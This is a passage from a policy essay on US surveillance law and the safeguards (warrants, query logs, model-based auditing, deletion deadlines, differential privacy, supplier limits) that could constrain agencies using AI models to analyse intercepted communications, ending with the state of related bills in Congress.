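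Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026) argue in *Ein neues Betriebssystem des Staates* that some of the lost efficiency is a benefit, because bureaucratic friction inside the police can act as a control, and software that speeds up the work removes it. When an officer has to request a file from another department, somebody there can ask why. But friction also delays officers who have a good reason, and it did not help the German police connect the NSU murders sooner.

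## Which safeguards can work at the point of analysis?

Several safeguards can still limit what an agency learns once a model can read all the data it holds, but none is enough alone. A warrant rule fails if the law doesn't count a model's reading as access. Logs help only if somebody outside the agency can see them, and a deletion deadline comes too late if a model has already written a profile of everyone in the data. The main reform bill in Congress would fix some of these weaknesses, but it hasn't passed.

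### Regulate the use or the collection?

Long before language models existed, lawyers were arguing about use restrictions, which limit what anyone may do with data they already lawfully hold. In *Of Diaries and Data Banks* (1995), the law professor Harold Krent argued that the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable seizures should also cover what officials later do with the things they seize. For example, the need to test a driver's blood for alcohol wouldn't justify police adding the driver's DNA to a database.

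In *Use Restrictions and the Future of Surveillance Law* (2011), Kerr argued on more practical grounds that rules on collection would protect people less and less because computers were starting to record so much of ordinary life. He therefore wanted the law to focus more on later stages, when a machine processes the data or a person sees the result.

In 2014, President Obama's council of science advisers, PCAST, recommended that policy focus more on the actual uses of big data and less on its collection and analysis. A use meant an event that could harm somebody, such as a refused loan. Under this approach, a model could read the Ohio engineer's email, and safeguards would apply only when somebody acted on the result.

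In 2015 a National Research Council committee concluded that no software could fully replace bulk collection of signals intelligence, because an agency that discovers a new suspect can look into that person's past only if somebody kept the records. The committee thought automatic controls could help protect privacy by isolating the data, restricting the queries a system accepts and auditing its use.

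Critics fear that such rules become an excuse to collect everything. Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed to American credit bureaus, which have worked under use rules since 1970. The law lets them keep files on most adults and restricts who may see the files and for what purposes. Hoofnagle thought the law had brought more transparency and fairer procedures but had left the bureaus largely unaccountable.

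Jones and Nissenbaum both fear unlimited collection. In Nissenbaum's theory of privacy, information should move only in ways that fit the setting where people shared it, so even collecting it needs a justification. In *The Mirage of Use Restrictions* (2017), Simmons argued that the Fourth Amendment has traditionally limited how the government gets information, and that courts should strengthen those limits rather than rely on use restrictions.

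Cheap analysis strengthens the case for both use rules and collection limits. A judge who approves collection today can't know what a model will be able to infer from the data in 2031, which supports Krent and Kerr. But a large store of data has also become more dangerous if use rules fail, because one official could have a model read all of it with a single prompt. A new government could also repeal the rules and keep the data. It makes sense to add use rules without giving up limits on collection.

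American agencies already depend mostly on rules about use for much of the data they collect abroad under Executive Order 12333. According to Just Security, this data almost certainly far exceeds what Section 702 brings in, because the order allows bulk collection without a target. One NSA programme recorded virtually every mobile call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The executive branch writes the rules for searching such data and no court supervises them, which is close to what the critics feared.

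### The phone-records programme

The largest American test of use rules began in 2006, when the FISC let the NSA collect records of a large share of Americans' phone calls. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long. The NSA could collect them without suspecting anyone, so people's main protection was a rule on analysis, which let the NSA start searches only from phone numbers it had specific reasons to link to terrorism.

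In 2009 the government told the court that a computer had been comparing new records with an alert list, and that only 1,935 of the 17,835 numbers on the list met the standard. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". The court had repeatedly renewed the programme based on inaccurate descriptions. The NSA had applied the standard to searches of its archive but not to the automatic comparison, and an agency could easily make the same mistake with an AI model.

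The programme suggests that a safeguard should bind the agency even when only a machine reads the data, still work when the machine performs millions of operations, and be verifiable by an outsider.

| Safeguard | Binds when no person reads? | Holds at millions of operations? | Can an outsider verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant for US-person queries | Only if a model's reading counts as access | Yes, by forcing the agency to run fewer | A judge sees the applications, but not queries that nobody reports |
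| Wider definition of "query" | Yes | Yes, if one reason can't cover every step | Not by itself |
| Logs of prompts, steps and outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agency can't edit them |
| Limits on breadth | Yes, if software enforces them | Yes, with a yearly total | The numbers, but not the purpose |
| Short retention | Yes | Yes | With difficulty, because copies may survive |
| Releasing only totals or matches | Yes | Yes | The program, but not always the list it searches for |
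| Automated auditing | Yes | Yes, with random samples | Only if the auditor is independent |
| Supplier's limits | Yes, if the model refuses | Yes | Rarely |

### A judge before the reading

The U.S. Senate's *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) would let an FBI analyst type the engineer's name into the Section 702 database without a warrant. The analyst would need a warrant, an order from the FISC or an emergency authorisation to read any messages the search returned, with exceptions for an imminent threat to life, consent and defending against cyberattacks. The rule would protect everyone in the United States as well as Americans abroad.

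The bill forbids any "officer or employee" from accessing the messages, and an agency lawyer could argue that a model is neither. But the bill's rules on records attribute automated access to the official who caused it, which suggests that a model reading the messages counts as access by that official. Adding a sentence to the bill that says this explicitly would remove the doubt.

A separate problem is that the analyst may see whether a search found anything. Suppose the analyst searches for the engineer's name together with "divorce", then "debt", then "turbine drawings". Even if nobody opened a message, three hits would reveal much of what the engineer had written about. A court might treat those results as content, but it would be safer to state this in the bill.

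In 2025 the four agencies used about 15,000 US-person terms, or about 60 per working day. Under a warrant rule, judges would see only the cases in which officials wanted to read the results, so they could probably handle the workload. They couldn't keep up with an AI agent that looked up 1,000 Americans a day, and the agency would have to abandon most of those searches. The rule would thus restore some of the practical limits that cheap analysis removed.

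The rule's main weakness is that it may not cover questions that name nobody. The bill covers queries that use an American's name or have "a significant purpose" of finding information about people it protects. An analyst could ask who might be giving the classmate turbine designs, and say the aim was to find a source of any nationality. If the engineer's email appeared in the answer, the analyst might be able to read it without a warrant.

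### Speed and missed threats

Intelligence officials object that applying for warrants would slow urgent investigations. ARI, which supports the bill, replies that the bill's emergency exception would put into statute the one that courts already recognise for foreign intelligence. But the bill's exception is narrower, because it requires an imminent threat of death or serious injury, while the courts' exception can cover any urgent intelligence. The theft of turbine designs wouldn't qualify under the bill's exception, although the FBI could still seek an emergency authorisation if it had probable cause.

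One objection is that officials often lack probable cause when they run a query. ARI answers that they could still check whether somebody is in the database. That helps, but officials can't tell from a hit alone whether an American is plotting with a foreign target, is the target's intended victim or has an innocent reason for the contact. Some investigations would probably stop there, and a few of those might have uncovered a real threat.

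Nobody has shown how often that would happen. ARI cites a 2023 report in which the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board said the agencies hadn't shown that US-person queries were nearly as valuable as Section 702 overall. The agencies could strengthen their case by publishing how many useful queries began without probable cause and produced information that a bare hit would not have revealed.

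### Prompts, agents and the word "terms"

The U.S. Senate bill would define a query as using terms, manually or automatically, to retrieve any Section 702 information, even from the results of an earlier query. This would cover every search an AI agent runs on that information. It would also cover filters like those the FISC objected to, and a question about the engineer that an analyst asked a model after searching for the classmate.

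But the bill keeps the word "terms", so one could still argue that having a model read the whole store is not a query. Congress could close that gap by combining the bill's rule on smaller sets with the broader wording of the House Rules Committee's April amendment.

A definition that broad might also require a written reason for every spam filter. Agencies would then probably write one reason to cover all their software, and could come to do the same for serious searches. Congress could exempt software that describes messages rather than people, so labeling a message "English" would need no reason, but labeling a person "recently divorced" would. The distinction is imperfect because the language of a message can hint at where its writer comes from.

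### What the log should hold

Under the bill, officials couldn't run a query without an electronic record of each term, the date, the person responsible and the facts that justified the query. They would need to add another entry before reading Americans' messages in the results. If software ran the query, the record would name the official who caused it, so an official would be responsible for every search an AI agent ran.

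These records would work well for typed searches but not for language models, because the required items don't include the model's answer or a list of what it read. Just Security points out that a model may answer the same question differently each time, so an auditor can't reliably recreate an answer from the prompt. Wen and Li found that a model can also read a name and leave it out of its answer. A useful log would therefore hold the prompt, the model version, each search, every item retrieved and the final answer. The model's explanation of its reasoning is also worth keeping, though AI companies concede that they can't yet reliably check how a model actually reasons.

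There is some evidence that logs catch misuse. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general told a senator about 12 cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. In one, a member of the military looked up six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on the first day with access, and an audit found the searches four days later. But another employee monitored nine women's phone numbers between 1998 and 2003, and that case was discovered because a woman suspected the employee was listening to her calls.

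The log would also be a sensitive database, because it would show whom the government suspected and contain some of their private messages. It would need its own access limits and deletion date.

### Using a model as the auditor

Overseers could also use cheap models to audit queries. Suppose the record of each query is 2,000 tokens long and the auditing model writes 500 tokens about it. At the prices given earlier, Claude Fable 5.2 could check all 15,000 US-person terms from 2025 for about $550. If agents ran ten million searches a year, checking them would cost about $360,000 with the same model and about $4,500 with the cheapest models.

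False alarms would be a bigger problem than cost. Suppose 0.66% of the ten million searches broke the querying standard, the same share as in the FBI audit mentioned earlier, and the auditing model caught 90% of them but wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. It would flag about 556,000 searches, of which only 11% would have broken the standard.

People couldn't review millions of searches, but they could review a random sample. If the true violation rate were 0.66%, a sample of 10,000 would usually measure it to within about 0.16 percentage points, whether the agency had run a million searches or a billion. The sample would almost certainly miss a single improper search for a senator, so auditors would also need alerts for searches of politicians, journalists and other sensitive names.

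A model that audits searches may share the mistakes of the model that ran them, especially if both come from the same company. The auditing model also can't find searches that are missing from the log, as happened with searches run through the FBI's old participants filter. An inspector general or court with its own model and a log the agency couldn't edit would be much more credible than an agency checking itself.

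### How broad may a question be?

The law could limit how many people's messages a model reads for one question, or how many people it may name. The phone-records programme had a limit of this kind. Analysts could go three steps from a suspicious number, first to its contacts, then to their contacts, then to the contacts of those people. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board calculated in 2014 that if everyone had 75 contacts, three steps from one number would reach more than 420,000 others, and two steps would reach about 5,600. President Obama cut the limit to two steps that year.

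Software can enforce a numerical limit, and anyone with the log can check whether it was followed. But an analyst who may read 1,000 people's messages for each question could read a million people's messages by asking 1,000 questions, so the law would also need a yearly limit. A numerical limit would also allow a search for the president's critics as readily as a search for bombers. The German approach, which requires a stronger reason for a more revealing analysis, deals with that problem better but is harder for software to enforce.

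### Deleting sooner

Deleting messages prevents AI models from analyzing them later. The U.S. Senate bill would generally require agencies to destroy, within five years, information about people the bill protects and unevaluated messages that might concern them. Agencies could keep material they had evaluated and specifically knew to contain foreign intelligence.

The section doesn't require a person to do the evaluation. If a model marked ten million messages as foreign intelligence, an agency could claim that the deadline no longer applied to them. Just Security adds that analysts themselves may keep more material, hoping that a model will later find connections they can't see.

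At 250 million messages a year, five years of messages would come to 1.25 billion, and an agency could use the cheapest models to read them all for about $75,000. A one-year limit would shrink the store by four-fifths, but it would also stop an agency from looking back more than a year when it discovers a new suspect, which was the National Research Council's point.

Even a short deadline for deletion offers little protection if a model profiles the engineer on the day the email arrives and the agency keeps the profile. The duty to delete would also have to cover summaries, labels and embeddings made from the messages, as well as models trained on them. Outsiders would still struggle to confirm that the agency had deleted every copy.

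### Releasing only totals or matches

Some technical methods let an organisation learn from data without seeing most of it. Differential privacy adds random noise to a total so that the answer hardly depends on any one person. If the engineer's emails are in the store, then for any possible answer:

chance of the answer with the engineer's emails ≤ e^ε × chance of the answer without them

The same limit applies in reverse, so with ε at 0.1, including the engineer's emails can make an answer at most about 11% more likely. But the ε values add up over repeated questions. After 100 questions the total is 10, and including the emails could make a given set of answers up to about 22,000 times more likely, a limit that protects almost nobody. An organisation therefore has to set a maximum total in advance and stop asking questions when it reaches it.

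The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, so the method works at a large scale. It would suit the European retailer that wants to count complaints, but it can't help an agency find a spy because it hides facts about individuals.

Other methods release only the matches between sets of records. In 2010 the FBI caught two bank robbers after it collected the numbers of more than 150,000 phones that had used cell towers near the banks and found one that had been near several of the robberies. Segal, Ford and Feigenbaum proposed in 2014 that investigators compare such lists in encrypted form, so they would learn only which phones appeared on several lists.

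The main risk is that somebody changes what the system looks for. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to match customers' photos against known child abuse images using a related technique. Critics warned that governments could demand searches for other images, and Apple dropped the plan the next year.

An agency can't answer a question such as "who may be planning an attack?" by comparing lists. It could instead run a model in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that can produce a signed record of the program it is running. A judge could approve a particular model and prompt, then check the record to confirm that the agency used them. Since 2024 Apple has used a similar system to let its phones check the software on its AI servers. But the agency would have the computer in its own building, and in 2025 researchers with physical access to the machine extracted secret keys from some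 enclaves using less than $1,000 of equipment. Using an enclave also wouldn't make a broad prompt any narrower.

### Limits set by the supplier

A company can train its model to refuse some analyses, or run software that blocks them. Telling models to protect privacy worked fairly well in Wen and Li's tests. But an agency that wanted the names would leave that instruction out, so the supplier would have to build the limit into the model or its servers.

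Contracts are even less certain. Just Security's *Claude and the Constitution* asks how the clauses of OpenAI's Pentagon agreement fit together, since one bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans but another allows domestic law enforcement where the law permits it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a court filing that Claude could collect more about Americans than the user intended, which a ban on intentional surveillance might not cover. The main weakness of contracts is that an agency can switch to another company's model, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed, or run a downloadable one.

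### The bills in Congress

Two Democrats and two Republicans introduced the Government Surveillance Reform Act in the Senate on 12 March 2026. Warren Davidson, a Republican, introduced the House version with three Democrats the same day. The last action listed for the U.S. House of Representatives' *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026) was its referral to two committees.

The bill would revive Section 702 until April 2030 with the new rules on queries, logs and deletion. It also contains the kind of use restriction Krent wanted. According to a summary from Senator Lee's office, *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, the law now limits the use of Section 702 information against Americans in criminal cases, and the bill would extend those limits to civil and administrative cases, such as those over tax penalties. The bill would also apply its querying rules to foreign intelligence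 collected outside FISA, including under Executive Order 12333.

The part on data purchases would stop federal law enforcement agencies from buying personal data about people the bill protects, and a separate section covers intelligence agencies. Senator Lee's office lists several exceptions. Under one, an agency could buy a large dataset if it had no reasonable way to exclude those people's data, as long as it followed rules from the Attorney General for removing as much of that data as possible. This could allow an agency to buy a whole file of phone locations, though an AI model might make it harder to claim that Americans' data couldn't be separated out. State and local police could keep buying data but would have to report some of their purchases.

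The bill tracker LegiPlex, in *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (2026), also lists the Protect Liberty and End Warrantless Surveillance Act, whose title includes a ban on data purchases, and bills that would only extend Section 702. Reformers came close in April 2024. The House split 212–212 on a warrant requirement, which therefore failed. Five days later it voted 219–199 to restrict data purchases, but the Senate never voted on that bill.

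The annual defence bill may set limits on AI sooner. *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (2026), from Senator Elissa Slotkin's office, said the Senate committee's version contained the first-ever guardrails on the Pentagon's use of AI, although Slotkin voted against the bill because of the war in Iran. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* explains that the text mostly follows a proposal by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and is less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who made one of those rival proposals, wanted to bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

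Limits on the Pentagon could apply to the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, but not to the FBI or CIA. The House passed its defence bill in July (Campbell, 2026, *GOP Rep. Called Israeli–U.S. Defense Tech Integration “Dangerous”*). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the Senate committee's version in mid-October, and negotiators hadn't finished a joint text by 18 November.

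Any bill this Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The same deadline applies to the attempt to renew Section 702 through the defence bill. Baratta reports that Himes, who is in line to chair the House Intelligence Committee, told *The Hill* that if Congress waits until early next year, "it's going to be a very different 702".
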